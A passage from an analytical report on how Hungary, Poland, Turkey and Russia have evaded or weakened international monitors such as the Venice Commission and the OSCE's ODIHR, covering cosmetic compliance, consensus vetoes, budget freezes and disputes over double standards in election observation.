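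Many of the other changes were real. The Commission welcomed 27 of them, including a limit on probationary periods and the right of judges to a hearing in disciplinary cases. The Council of Europe (2012) called the amendments a "commendable step in the right direction" in the headline announcing the opinion, but the Hungarian Government's *Parliament has passed amendments to judicial laws* stated that they "did not alter this framework". Both descriptions were accurate. Parliament had fixed many details, but the Commission still thought the office's president had too much power for one person, which a count of accepted recommendations would not have shown.

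Parliament abolished case transfers in 2013, but the council remained weak long after that. The European Commission (2020) reported that the council struggled to counterbalance the office's president, and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2021), a human rights group, was still asking for the changes the Venice Commission had recommended. The EU then made giving the council stronger powers a condition of Hungary's pandemic recovery money, and Amnesty International Hungary (2023) checked the government's proposal against each condition. Parliament passed a reform in May 2023. That December, eleven years after the Venice Commission's first advice, the EU unblocked about €10 billion in other funds.

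### The Fourth Amendment

The preamble to Hungary's new constitution declared the communist constitution of 1949 invalid. That earlier text, heavily rewritten in 1989, had been the basis for two decades of Constitutional Court rulings. In its 2011 opinion, the Venice Commission worried that the declaration could be used to justify ignoring those rulings. Hungarian officials assured the Commission that the sentence was only "a political statement", according to *Main concerns regarding the 4th Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013), an analysis by Hungarian NGOs.

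In March 2013 Hungary's parliament adopted the Fourth Amendment, which repealed the Constitutional Court's rulings from before the new constitution took effect. The court later held that it could still use its old arguments where the old and new texts matched, so the damage was smaller than critics had feared. But the government had answered the Commission's objection with its assurance alone, giving up nothing and leaving the text unchanged.

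The amendment also put rules into the constitution that the Constitutional Court had struck down when they were ordinary laws. Because the rules were now part of the constitution, the court could no longer strike them down for violating it. PACE called it "unacceptable" that the amendment knowingly contained such provisions. In June 2013 the Venice Commission concluded that the amendment resulted from "an instrumental view of the Constitution as a political means", the Council of Europe reported.

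Some of the government's replies were honest disagreement. For example, when the draft opinion criticised how the amendment defined the family, the Hungarian Government's *Comments of the Government of Hungary on the Draft Opinion* (2013) replied that the sentence on the family did not contain a legal definition. This argument may or may not be right, but anyone can check it against the text.

### Reasonable rules that do harm together

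In *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, the Princeton legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele describes how a government can defend a harmful law by copying it from a respected democracy. One example is constituency sizes. The Venice Commission recommends that they differ from the norm by no more than 10 per cent, but German law allows 25 per cent. Germany's party lists largely correct the resulting distortion. Hungary adopted constituencies that varied as much as Germany's but combined them with an Italian rule that gives the winner extra list seats. Critics of the constituencies then had to explain why Hungary could not do what Germany did.

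Scheppele's earlier article, *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), argues that governance checklists fail because each item can pass while the combination does serious harm. The succession rule in the table is an example. Electing the head of court administration by a two-thirds majority sounds like a safeguard against one-party control, and deputies fill vacant posts in most organisations. Together, these rules let a party that had lost an election but kept a third of the seats leave its appointee's deputy in charge of the courts.

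The Hungarian Government (2013) counted 12 Venice Commission opinions on Hungary in three years. Eight of them concerned separate laws that needed a two-thirds majority to pass or change. Assessing laws one at a time makes it easier to miss their combined effect, although the Commission did judge the court reform as a whole in 2012.

### Poland

Poland's government was mostly openly defiant, though it made some cosmetic changes. The Law and Justice party won the parliamentary election of October 2015, and in December it changed the rules of the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews laws. The new rules required 13 of the Tribunal's 15 judges to hear important cases and a two-thirds majority to strike down a law. The Tribunal also had to take most cases in order of arrival, so a new law could be in force for years before the judges reached it.

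Foreign minister Witold Waszczykowski asked the Venice Commission for an opinion the day after the lower house passed the law, before the Senate had approved it. He may have expected a milder answer. On 9 March 2016 the Tribunal ruled the changes unconstitutional, and the government refused to publish the ruling, a step required for it to take effect. Two days later the Commission concluded that the changes endangered the rule of law and called on the government to publish the ruling. It also criticised the previous majority for trying to fill Tribunal seats that were not yet vacant. The government rejected the main conclusions.

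In July parliament passed a new law on the Tribunal. It cut the number of judges needed from 13 to 11 and dropped the requirement for a two-thirds majority. But it let any four judges delay an important case for up to six months. Law and Justice was steadily filling seats on the Tribunal, so it could soon expect to have four sympathetic judges. In its October 2016 opinion, the Commission acknowledged the improvements but found that the law would still seriously hamper the Tribunal. The government stayed away from the session in Venice where the Commission adopted the opinion.

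These procedural rules soon mattered much less. The Tribunal's president retired in December 2016, and Poland's president appointed a successor whom the governing party favoured. She admitted three judges whom parliament had elected to seats that were already taken. Once the government had a friendly majority on the Tribunal, it no longer needed rules to slow the Tribunal down and could repeal them. A monitor that compared only the procedural rules might have reported an improvement.

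The opposition, which controlled the Senate, also used the Commission. In December 2019 the lower house passed a bill to punish judges who questioned whether other judges had been properly appointed, and the Senate's speaker asked the Commission for an urgent opinion. In January 2020 the Commission advised parliament not to adopt the bill. The Senate rejected it, but the lower house overrode the Senate, and the president signed the law in February. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it breached EU law.

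Researchers distinguish this behaviour from creative compliance. Hernández (2024) calls it "defiant non-compliance", a deliberate strategy that includes ignoring warnings, disobeying EU court rulings and questioning the EU court's authority. Uitz (2021) observed that governments were starting to use overt defiance alongside creative compliance. Monitors can detect defiance more easily, because they don't have to search for a loophole when a government refuses to publish a court ruling.

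Poland's coalition that took office in December 2023 consulted the Commission on its own plans for the Tribunal, the judicial council and the judges the previous government's council had nominated. In 2024 the Commission advised against a law annulling all of those judges' appointments at once. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the former government, sent the bills on the council and the Tribunal to the disputed Tribunal instead of signing them.

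By October 2026 Poland still had not settled the status of the judges the old council had nominated. In March the Commission had examined the government's proposal, and in June the president's rival bill, which would validate all the appointments. The president's bill was nominally meant to restore the right to a fair trial, but according to CEPC it attached legal consequences to challenging an appointment. The Commission thought the bill would undo the effects of European court rulings and deepen the crisis. It was just as cautious about reopening old judgments, and wanted deadlines and proof that an irregularly appointed judge had substantially affected the case.

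### Turkey

After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey's government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees. Emergency decrees listed most of them by name, without giving individual reasons or evidence. In October the Constitutional Court held that it could not review emergency decrees, so it was unclear whether any Turkish court would hear the dismissed employees' cases.

In its December 2016 opinion, the Venice Commission accepted that Turkey had faced a dangerous conspiracy but found that the government had gone beyond what the emergency allowed. It supported the Council of Europe Secretary General's proposal for a special body to review the dismissals. The body would have to be independent, examine each case individually, give reasons for its decisions and be able to restore people to their former positions.

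Turkey created an inquiry commission by decree in January 2017. Ministers chose five of its seven members. It worked from written files and held no hearings. Under the original rules, reinstated academics generally had to go to a different university.

The inquiry commission also gave the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg a reason to reject cases. The court normally requires people to try every effective remedy at home first. Gökhan Köksal, a teacher dismissed by decree, had applied to the court directly. In June 2017, in *Köksal v. Turkey*, the court declared his application inadmissible because he now had to go to the inquiry commission, then the administrative courts and then the Constitutional Court. The inquiry commission had not yet begun to accept applications. The judges said they might later reconsider whether the remedy was effective, but the court rejected thousands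 of similar applications on the same ground.

The judges had good reasons for this, since they could not have examined 100,000 dismissals themselves and Turkey had created the kind of body the Council of Europe had asked for. But the government gained years in which it did not have to defend the dismissals before an international court. A monitor that recommends a new remedy should therefore say how quickly the remedy must work and what should happen if it does not.

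By January 2023 the inquiry commission had decided about 127,000 applications and accepted almost 18,000 of them, or 14 per cent. The administrative courts later reversed some of the rejections, so the final share is higher. A low success rate does not prove that the reviews were unfair, since many of the dismissals might have been justified. The pace gives more reason for doubt, because the inquiry commission averaged about 100 decisions every working day after issuing its first in December 2017. Its staff prepared the files, but its seven members could hardly have given each one much thought. Still, the process provided some real redress, because thousands of people got their jobs back.

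Turkey openly ignored the Commission's advice on its presidential system. In March 2017 the Commission called the proposed constitutional amendments "a dangerous step backwards". It accepted that a country may choose a presidential system, as the United States has. But a US president needs the Senate's consent to appoint ministers and cannot dissolve Congress, whereas the Turkish president would be able to appoint ministers alone and call new parliamentary elections. Turkey put the amendments to a referendum in April without changing them.

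### Fidesz appeals to the Commission

In 2026 the opposition party Tisza replaced Fidesz in Hungary's government. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, notes that Tisza won 70 per cent of the seats with 54 per cent of the vote, almost the same figures as Fidesz in 2022. Sadurski describes Prime Minister Péter Magyar as countering Fidesz by using his constitutional majority as Fidesz had used its own.

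In June Hungary's parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn* (Bayer, 2026) reports that the limit will apply to Magyar and, retroactively, to Viktor Orbán, the former Fidesz prime minister. No other living former prime minister has served that long, so for now the rule excludes only Orbán.

The Seventeenth Amendment went much further. Parliament adopted it on 13 July, ending President Tamás Sulyok's term early and limiting how long MPs may serve (OSW, *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier*, 2026). The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which had fought Fidesz's court laws, objected that the government had allowed five days for public comment when the law required at least eight (Molnár, *Hosszabbítást kér az Alaptörvény módosításának véleményezésére a Helsinki Bizottság*, 2026).

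Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission for an opinion before the government submitted any amendment. Eörsi (2026) argues in *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát* that the Commission reviews laws and drafts, not political intentions. Eörsi adds that Fidesz, while in office, had ignored the Commission's opinions and that Sulyok had never urged the party to heed any international body.

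Magyar himself invited the Commission's delegation, which was due in Hungary on 2 July, according to *A Velencei Bizottság Magyarországra jön, Sulyok Tamás elmozdítását is vizsgálják* (Tüske, 2026). Parliament voted 11 days later without waiting for the Commission's opinion. That day, Sulyok's office announced that the Commission had moved his requests from its urgent procedure to its ordinary one, according to Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026). The Commission was then due to discuss them in October.

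The government later added questions about drafting a new constitution. The Commission now expects to adopt its opinion on 11 or 12 December 2026, according to *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (Sereg, 2026). As of early December it had not done so. The extra questions may show a real interest in advice, but they also helped postpone an opinion on a change that parliament had already made.

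Fidesz gave the delegation its own legal analysis on 29 October. In it, Fidesz objects that the amendment ended the terms of the president and five constitutional judges early and could permanently bar former MPs from re-election. Fidesz also criticises a new asset recovery office for having very broad powers and too few ways to appeal against them, according to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026). Fidesz's record does not make these objections wrong. In 2013 the Commission criticised a Fidesz majority for treating the constitution as a political tool, and it can hardly judge Tisza by a weaker standard. The Tisza government can answer that Fidesz filled these posts with loyalists who might block reform, and the Commission will have to decide whether that justifies removing them early.

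### How to detect cosmetic compliance

Follow-up opinions are probably the easiest way to detect compliance on paper only. In 2012 the five rapporteurs who had criticised Hungary's court laws also reviewed the amendments, and they found the main loopholes within four months of the vote. But they carried out that review only because PACE asked for it. A monitor could schedule a second review whenever a government says it has complied, and begin the published findings with the powers that remain instead of the number of improvements.

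Even carefully rereading a law cannot show how officials use it, so a monitor needs to decide in advance what should change in practice. In Hungary, it could have counted the dismissed judges who returned to their old posts and the competitions the judicial office cancelled. In Turkey, it could have tracked how long applicants waited and how many got their own jobs back. However, governments hold most of these figures, and a law's effects can take years to appear. In 2021, the Commission said the impact of Hungary's Ninth Amendment would depend on later legislation, according to Agence Europe's *Council of Europe’s Venice Commission calls for revision of Ninth Amendment*.

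Reading laws together works best when the monitor starts from a result it is worried about. It might ask whether a party that loses an election could keep its own people in charge of the courts, and then look for every rule that affects the answer: who elects the head of the courts, who replaces her, how long she serves and who can change the law. This takes longer than checking one bill and requires more judgement, so governments will find more to dispute. But if a government fixes one of those rules and moves the same power to another, the monitor will still reach the same answer.

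## How have consensus rules and budget vetoes been used against the monitors?

A government that dislikes a monitor's findings can also target the monitor's money and staff. In the OSCE, any one of the 57 states can block a budget, an appointment or a meeting by objecting. How much harm this does depends on what happens when the states fail to agree.

| Decision that needs consensus | What happens if one state objects |
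|---|---|
| Annual budget | Each month the OSCE may spend a twelfth of its last approved budget |
| Heads of ODIHR and other institutions | The post falls vacant when the term ends |
| Chairmanship for the coming year | Nobody can convene the Permanent Council |
| A field mission's mandate | The mission closes when the mandate runs out |
| Annual human rights meeting | The meeting does not take place |

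Kantaria argues that the monthly payments, known as "provisional twelfths", make long-term planning very difficult. But ODIHR is still safer than a field mission, because its mandate has no end date. A hostile government can restrict its funding but would need every other government's consent to abolish it.

### Closed missions and a cancelled meeting

States renew field missions for a year or less at a time, so a government can close one by withholding its consent. Russia closed the OSCE's mission in Georgia this way after the 2008 war, because it wanted a separate mission for South Ossetia, which it had just recognised as a state. In 2017 Azerbaijan ended the OSCE's office in Yerevan over the office's support for mine clearance, which Azerbaijan linked to the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh.

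The largest mission to close was the Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine. It had documented ceasefire violations since 2014 and arranged local truces so that crews could repair pipes and power lines. Russia refused to renew the mission's mandate, which expired on 31 March 2022, five weeks after the full-scale invasion. In April Russia detained three of the mission's staff. The OSCE's secretary general was still negotiating the release of former staff in 2026, according to SHR Monitor, a news site that covers the organisation.

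In 2021 Russia also blocked the Human Dimension Implementation Meeting, which usually brought up to 1,500 officials and activists to Warsaw each September to discuss how well states were keeping their human rights promises. Norway's *Joint Statement Human Dimension Implementation Meeting 2021* (2021) points out that national leaders had ordered a meeting every year. But the procedural decisions still needed consensus, and Russia refused to join it.

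The journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein (2021) reports in *Russia blocks holding of OSCE human rights conference, diplomats say* that Russia said it wanted neo-Nazism on the conference agenda. Western diplomats replied that states could have raised it under several existing items. Some suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism during its parliamentary election, which fell at the same time.

The country chairing the OSCE can call a conference without consensus, and from 2022 the chairs held one in Warsaw instead. Russia boycotted it in 2022 and 2023 and declared that it would treat any conclusions as "null and void", according to TASS's *Russia to boycott OSCE Conference on Human Dimension in Warsaw*. Activists could still speak there, but Russian officials no longer had to attend and hear them.

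### Empty posts

In July 2020 ODIHR's director, Ingibjörg Sólrún Gísladóttir, lost her post along with the OSCE's secretary general, its representative on media freedom and its high commissioner on national minorities. All four had served three years, and a second term was normally a formality, according to Liechtenstein (2020), in *OSCE Faces Unprecedented Leadership Vacuum*.

Tajikistan and Turkey blocked an extension of Gísladóttir's term. They complained that ODIHR had allowed criminals and terrorists to register for the Warsaw meeting. Asia-Plus' *How Tajikistan blocked term extensions for key OSCE officials* (2020) identifies the groups they meant. Tajikistan's delegation had walked out in 2016 over the Islamic Renaissance Party, which the government accuses, without credible evidence, of a coup attempt. Turkey's had walked out in 2017 over a New York foundation that Turkey links to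 the preacher Fethullah Gülen. The OSCE had no clear criteria for admitting such groups, so the two governments had some grounds for complaint. But Gísladóttir could have satisfied them only by turning away their exiled opponents.

Azerbaijan and Tajikistan blocked a second term for the media freedom representative, Harlem Désir, whom Azerbaijan accused of "excessive criticism". Azerbaijan was willing to keep Gísladóttir. In a statement attached to the OSCE's *1274th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2020), it argued that nobody had a right to a second term, and that states hold the institutions accountable through fixed terms and the budget. The principle is reasonable, since somebody should be able to replace a bad director, but the consensus rule allows the government that an official has criticised most to block that official's reappointment alone.

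France, Canada, Norway, Iceland and Armenia, which were among the officials' supporters, then made matters worse by refusing to keep the secretary general and the high commissioner unless the other two also stayed. States had appointed all four in 2017 as a package that balanced regions and interests. The five countries may have hoped to deter objections, but a package also gives states more to object to. If each of the 57 states independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to any given candidate (an invented figure), one candidate would fail 44 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁷) and a package of four would fail 90 per cent (1 − 0.99²²⁸). In practice governments bargain, so appointments succeed much more often than this.

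The posts had been empty since July by the time ministers met in December to fill them, as Radio Free's *OSCE expected to overcome leadership vacuum at ministerial* (2020) reported. ODIHR still had a first deputy director, Katarzyna Gardapkhadze, and the OSCE announced that the chair supported her in keeping the office running. ODIHR observed elections in Kyrgyzstan, Georgia and the United States that autumn, so the vacancy did little visible harm to its election work.

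The greater danger is that a director who wants a second term may soften reports on governments that could refuse it. There is no evidence that any director has done this. A single, longer term would remove the temptation, though governments could still block a successor.

All four terms were about to end again in December 2023, and the OSCE also had no chair for 2024, because Russia and Belarus had rejected Estonia. Three days before ministers met in Skopje, a compromise emerged for Malta, which is not in NATO, to take the chair. According to TASS, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that three more months would be long enough to find more capable people for the four posts.

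Ministers settled on nine-month terms. The European Union said in a statement attached to the decision (OSCE, 2023) that one state had blocked both full three-year terms and a one-year compromise. Jamestown Foundation's *OSCE in Russia's Tight Grip at Year-End Meeting* identifies that state as Russia. The terms ended on 3 September 2024, and the posts were empty again until ministers agreed on successors in December.

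In early December 2026 the OSCE still had no chair for 2027. Cyprus had applied two years earlier, but Turkey withheld its consent, according to SHR Monitor. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway then came forward, but none had everyone's support when ministers left Lugano on 4 December (Ticinonews, *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione*, 2026). Xinhua reported that some Western governments questioned Azerbaijan's candidacy on human rights grounds, so defenders of the monitors withhold consent too. The Swiss official who closed the meeting warned that without a chair there would be "no more Permanent Council, no more decisions and no more dialogue" (Ziegler, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*, 2026).

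### Five years without a budget

The OSCE's 2021 budget was €138.2 million, so the provisional twelfths came to about €11.5 million a month. Russia blocked later budgets mainly because of ODIHR. But Liechtenstein reports that Azerbaijan and Armenia also used their vetoes over the OSCE's activities in the Nagorno-Karabakh conflict, so a dispute unrelated to elections helped block ODIHR's budget.

The OSCE's budget was frozen at €138.2 million while consumer prices in the euro area rose by about 19 per cent between 2021 and 2025, so by 2025 it bought about 16 per cent less. In 2023 the OSCE had to ask states for voluntary payments into a special fund to cover its running costs. *Back from the brink* (Liechtenstein, 2023) quotes Secretary General Helga Schmid as calling the fund "the only way we could avoid insolvency".

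On 4 December 2025 the United States threatened to leave the OSCE. Brendan Hanrahan, a State Department official, told ministers in Vienna that his government expected the OSCE to cut its annual budget by at least €15 million by December 2026. According to the US Mission to the OSCE's *Plenary Statement* (2025), he wanted the organization to spend its money on missions that support peace, "not on hosting conferences or writing reports". Election observers mainly produce reports. He also asked for a minimum contribution from every state, which would make membership, and the veto that comes with it, more expensive for states that pay very little.

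Hanrahan added that monitoring "can only be effective with the full cooperation of the states involved". ODIHR needs visas and accreditation, but if monitoring required full cooperation, every incumbent could decide whether to be monitored. Eleven months after Hanrahan's statement, the United States held its midterm elections without inviting ODIHR.

In a comment on *The US threatens to leave the OSCE unless the organization implements reforms* (Liechtenstein, 2025), the political scientist P. Terrence Hopmann also noted that Hanrahan's speech called for missions that support peace but did not mention who had withdrawn the consent that most missions in conflict areas needed.

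On 19 March 2026 the states agreed on a budget of €123.1 million, 10.9 per cent less than in 2021. The cut exceeded the American demand by less than 1 per cent. According to the OSCE (2026), more than 100 of about 2,000 staff would have to leave. *OSCE 2026 Unified Budget approved*, by the Italian Delegation to the OSCE, puts the cut at 8.1 per cent for the autonomous institutions, which include ODIHR, and 9.1 per cent for most of the Secretariat. The cuts therefore did not single out the human rights bodies.

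The fall in real terms was much larger. If prices rose by another 2 per cent in 2026, they were about 22 per cent higher than in 2021, and the new budget was worth

€123.1 million / 1.22 ≈ €101 million

in 2021 prices. That is 27 per cent less than the OSCE had in 2021. About two thirds of the loss would have happened without the American cut, if the old budget had simply continued. The vetoes are not to blame for all of that, because Schmid said that the budget had already gone more than a decade without nominal growth. The institutions' loss comes to about 25 per cent. ODIHR may have lost more purchasing power than this, because prices in Poland, where it is based, rose faster than in the euro area.

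At its 2019 rate of 11.5 per cent, the United States would have paid about €16 million towards the old budget. So the OSCE gave up nearly as much money to keep the United States as it would have lost if the country had left. The other states may still have found this worthwhile, because they kept an important member and their own dues fell.

States agreed on the next budget, for 2027, much faster, and the OSCE (2026) announced the agreement on 27 November 2026. Мамров (2026) reports in *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро* that the budget is €123.2 million, 0.1 per cent more than in 2026. Russia's ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said that Russia had agreed because the drafters had listened to its objections, and that spending on the human rights institutions would stay at the 2026 level.

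Polyansky presented this as a Russian success, but it cost ODIHR only about €16,000, which is what a 0.1 per cent increase would have added to its core budget of around €16 million. Inflation of 2 per cent costs ODIHR 20 times as much, and that loss can continue without Russia persuading anyone.

### Ways round a veto

Individual states can pay for work that the OSCE as a whole will not fund. In 2022 Russia ended both the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine and its project office there. Thirty states and the European Union then financed a replacement programme through voluntary contributions. According to SHR Monitor, Lavrov complained that Western governments funded such projects "without any consultation with other countries". He had a point, because voluntary funding moves control from all 57 states to the donors. Kantaria recommends more voluntary money but warns against letting donors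 decide exactly what it is for.

Election observation already relies on a similar arrangement, since governments pay for the observers they lend. Freezing ODIHR's budget does not directly reduce the number of observers governments can send, but ODIHR still needs its own money for the experts who run each mission and write its findings.

The strongest way around a veto is the Moscow Mechanism, which the participating States created in October 1991. A state that believes human rights commitments are under a "particularly serious threat" in another state can, with the support of at least nine others, have independent experts investigate without the accused state's consent. The government under investigation can keep the experts out of the country but cannot stop them from reporting.

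Belarus did not invite ODIHR in time to observe its presidential election of August 2020. After the authorities violently put down protests against the result, 17 states invoked the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism on 17 September. Wolfgang Benedek, an Austrian professor of international law, investigated. Belarus did not cooperate, so he worked from abroad with testimony, documents and video. In his report, published on 5 November, he concluded that the election had not been transparent, free or fair and that the security forces had committed massive and systematic human rights violations. He recommended a new election.

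President Alexander Lukashenko ignored the recommendation and stayed in power. But Belarus could not prevent an official OSCE investigation, and an outside group later began collecting evidence for future trials, as Benedek had also recommended. Under the mechanism, Benedek issued a finding on the election within seven weeks, but he could not replace observers who would have watched the voting and counting.

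The mechanism exists because every state, including the Soviet Union, accepted it in 1991, and abolishing it would take consensus. A monitor's founders may similarly have only a short period in which governments will agree to give up a veto. The mechanism is limited in practice because ten governments must be willing to accuse another one publicly, and it is easier to find ten against Belarus than against a powerful ally.

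### The Council of Europe could outvote Russia but still needed its money

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, PACE suspended the voting rights of its Russian members. Russia then stayed away from PACE, and in June 2017 it stopped paying its dues of about €33 million a year, roughly 7 per cent of the Council's budget.

The Council could have suspended Russia for not paying. Its leaders worried about losing the money, and about Russians losing access to the European Court of Human Rights if Russia left. In June 2019 PACE voted 118 to 62 to change its rules so that the Russian delegation could return with full voting rights, although Russia had not given up Crimea. Russia resumed its payments, and Ukraine's delegation walked out in protest.

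Russia had no veto in PACE, but withholding money for two years got it much of what a veto would have. The concern for Russian citizens was real, so money cannot fully explain the decision. Still, a monitor that decides by majority needs reserves or replacement donors, or its largest contributors will have leverage beyond their votes.

The Council acted differently after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It suspended Russia on 25 February 2022, a day after the invasion began. On 15 March, PACE voted without opposition that Russia could no longer be a member, and Russia announced that it was leaving. The Committee of Ministers ended its membership the next day. The other members were now prepared to lose Russia's dues. The expulsion was a serious loss for Russians, who cannot ask the court in Strasbourg to hear complaints about violations their government has committed since 16 September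 2022.

### Does consensus keep hostile governments inside?

Defenders of the consensus rule argue that it gives governments such as Russia's a reason to stay, and that a monitor has more influence over members than over outsiders. Kantaria partly agrees and recommends making procedures more flexible rather than suspending states, so that the OSCE can remain a forum for dialogue.

Russia's OSCE membership has some value for monitors. Russia is still bound by its OSCE commitments, so other states can use the Moscow Mechanism against it, as 38 of them did in July 2022 to examine its repression at home. Russian diplomats also have to hear criticism in Vienna every week. The Council of Europe no longer offers Russians comparable protection.

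But staying in the OSCE has not made Russia accept monitoring. It has not invited ODIHR to a national election since 2021, and it closed the mission in Ukraine while keeping its seat. Russia is not clearly attached to the organisation either. During the Lugano meeting, Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Grushko said that the OSCE was losing its reason to exist and would eventually die unless the West changed course, Xinhua reported. Russia may stay partly because its seat lets it block decisions.

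The Council of Europe is the best test of whether majority voting would have driven Russia out of the OSCE. Russia stayed in the Council for 26 years even though other members could outvote it, and in 2019 it pressed hard to regain its voting rights. It left only when the others were about to expel it. The United States had a full veto in the OSCE and still threatened to leave. The consensus rule therefore seems to matter less to whether governments stay than its defenders suggest, although the behavior of two powerful countries cannot show how Tajikistan or Azerbaijan would act.

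Consensus is easier to defend for adopting standards than for running the body that applies them. Governments find it harder to dismiss standards they have accepted, but this does not justify letting each of them veto the monitor's budget every year or its director every three years. States could adopt standards by consensus and decide budgets and appointments by a large majority. If no such majority agreed on a budget, last year's would continue, adjusted for inflation. In the OSCE, though, any government that benefits from the present rule can veto this change too.

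## Do the monitors apply double standards?

Governments that restrict ODIHR's observers or budget often justify this by accusing it of double standards. The presidents of nine countries in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS) made the accusation together in Moscow on 3 July 2004: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova, Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. According to RFE/RL (2004), they complained that the OSCE paid "selective attention" to certain states and ignored problems in others, that its human rights work covered only the CIS and the former Yugoslavia, and that ODIHR's election monitoring was often politicised. Azerbaijan did not sign, but its alternative draft contained the same accusation.

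CIS leaders issued another declaration in Astana that September. The American ambassador to the OSCE called it a Russian "trial balloon", according to WikiLeaks' *cable 04BRUSSELS4183* (2004). In Munich in February 2007, Putin complained that people were turning the OSCE into "a vulgar instrument" for the foreign policy of one country or group of countries (*Speech by Vladimir Putin 2007*). In 2011 Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, objected to the "huge delegations" that ODIHR sent to watch elections, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Raps OSCE Election 'Double Standards'* (2011). Russia's foreign ministry repeated the accusation in August 2026.

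All participating States have the same commitments, but ODIHR decides which elections several hundred observers will examine. More observers find more faults, and other governments may then use those findings to withhold aid or recognition. If ODIHR chose countries unfairly, its reports could be accurate about each country and still give a misleading picture of the region.

The accusers had an obvious motive, since RFE/RL notes that ODIHR had criticised most of the previous decade's elections in all nine countries. Their own observers were also inconsistent. Ghebali points out that CIS observers praised the second round of Ukraine's 2004 presidential election, which ODIHR found massively fraudulent, and then called the repeat vote "illegitimate", although ODIHR saw no major irregularities in it. Still, the accusers' motive doesn't make their accusation wrong. It combines three claims: that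 ODIHR covers countries unequally, that it judges them by different criteria, and that other governments punish the same faults differently.

### Do the missions mostly go east?

The monitors do apply double standards. For its first decade ODIHR did not observe elections in Western Europe or North America, because it considered monitoring a mature democracy an expensive formality. The disputed Florida count in the 2000 American presidential election made this hard to defend. That November, Russia and Belarus proposed that ODIHR compare the election laws of all 55 states then in the OSCE. Eschenbächer and Knoll acknowledge that both Florida and the complaints about double standards led ODIHR to change its practice. It sent a small team to Cyprus in 2001, and others to France, Turkey and the United States in 2002.

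The missions still differed greatly in size. The OSCE reported that around 270 of its observers watched Belarus's parliamentary election in October 2004. Some 600 observers from five organisations watched Ukraine's presidential election that autumn, while fewer than 100 watched the American election two days after Ukraine's first round. In 2010 ODIHR sent full missions to Ukraine, Tajikistan, Georgia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Kyrgyzstan, Azerbaijan, Moldova and Belarus, all former Soviet or Yugoslav republics, and small teams to Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. Garavoglia (2015) still described Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia as the usual destinations.

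However, the size of a mission does not depend only on whether a country is friendly to the West. Hungary, a member of both NATO and the EU, got a small team in 2010, limited missions in 2014 and 2018, and full missions in 2022 and 2026. Slovenia, a former Yugoslav republic, got only a small team in 2026. Before the American election of 2020, ODIHR's needs assessment recommended 100 long-term and 400 short-term observers, many more than for Armenia in 2026. The pandemic then forced ODIHR to send a much smaller mission.

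These cases fit ODIHR's explanation, that it chooses the format according to need, better than Putin's. But most of them are recent, and the accusers had a stronger case in 2004. Evers writes that ODIHR at that time chose countries by whether they were "emerging from a non-democratic past", which a government could not change by holding a good election. ODIHR sometimes argued that it lacked the money and staff to observe everywhere. Evers finds this "barely credible", because ODIHR could have sent a few full missions to western countries and fewer observers to eastern countries that had earned good reports.

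### Does the same fault get the same criticism?

ODIHR explains that it applies the same criteria to every state and, since April 2018, has used the same four grades to rate how far each has followed its advice. But Eschenbächer and Knoll report that its early missions to the West had a different purpose, to highlight good practice, and that ODIHR asked its 2002 team in the United States to learn from any it found. Observers looking for good examples are likely to write a friendlier report than observers looking for fraud, even if both use the same criteria.

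Germany's 2009 election shows how a mission's format can also soften criticism. ODIHR's 15 experts found that a body made up mostly of party nominees decided which other parties could run, and that the criteria were vague. A party it rejected could not go to court until after the election. In Belarus, faults like these could easily have appeared in a critical statement the day after the vote. But ODIHR had sent Germany only an assessment mission, so the findings came out 11 weeks after the election, in a final report whose first page praised the country's "solid experience in conducting democratic elections".

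The experts did criticise these rules and recommend changes, and in 2012 Germany amended its constitution so that rejected parties could appeal before the vote. So ODIHR held Germany to the same standard, but far fewer people heard about it. A milder tone was also reasonable, because the German parties ODIHR consulted said they could compete on equal terms, and a bad rule does more harm where a government exploits it. But the tone of a report then depends partly on what observers think of the government, which is what the critics object to.

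The commitments themselves, written as one-party rule was ending in the East, may also favour Western countries. Evers lists several problems in Western countries that the original commitments do not cover, including party financing, opaque changes to constituency boundaries and elections run by party representatives. He also lists laws that stop former prisoners from voting, but that example is debatable because the Copenhagen Document guarantees universal and equal suffrage to adult citizens, and ODIHR has repeatedly criticised such laws in American states.

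There is a clearer gap in Estonia and Latvia, where many Russian-speaking residents cannot vote in national elections because they are not citizens. Ghebali notes that the head of Russia's election commission raised this at an OSCE meeting in 2004. The Copenhagen promise covers only citizens, so neither country broke it by excluding these residents. Observers can apply this rule identically everywhere and still have little to say about a group Russia cares about.

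Kelley found that monitors tend to go easier on governments their members or donors want to protect, which gives some support to the claim that ODIHR applies different criteria to different countries. But the finding covers many organisations, and ODIHR has since strongly criticised Western allies such as Hungary. There is better evidence that ODIHR gives similar faults different publicity than that it judges them by different criteria.

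### Do governments punish the same findings equally?

The accusation of double standards is strongest when it concerns how governments respond to flawed elections, so it should be directed at them rather than at ODIHR. After Belarus's flawed presidential election of March 2006, the European Union banned President Lukashenko and other officials from entering. It imposed no sanctions on Azerbaijan after the 2013 election, although the OSCE's observers had negatively assessed most of the vote counts they watched. In 2022 the EU agreed to double its gas imports from Azerbaijan. The cases differ because the Belarusian police had also broken up protests, but Azerbaijan's gas probably helped it avoid sanctions.

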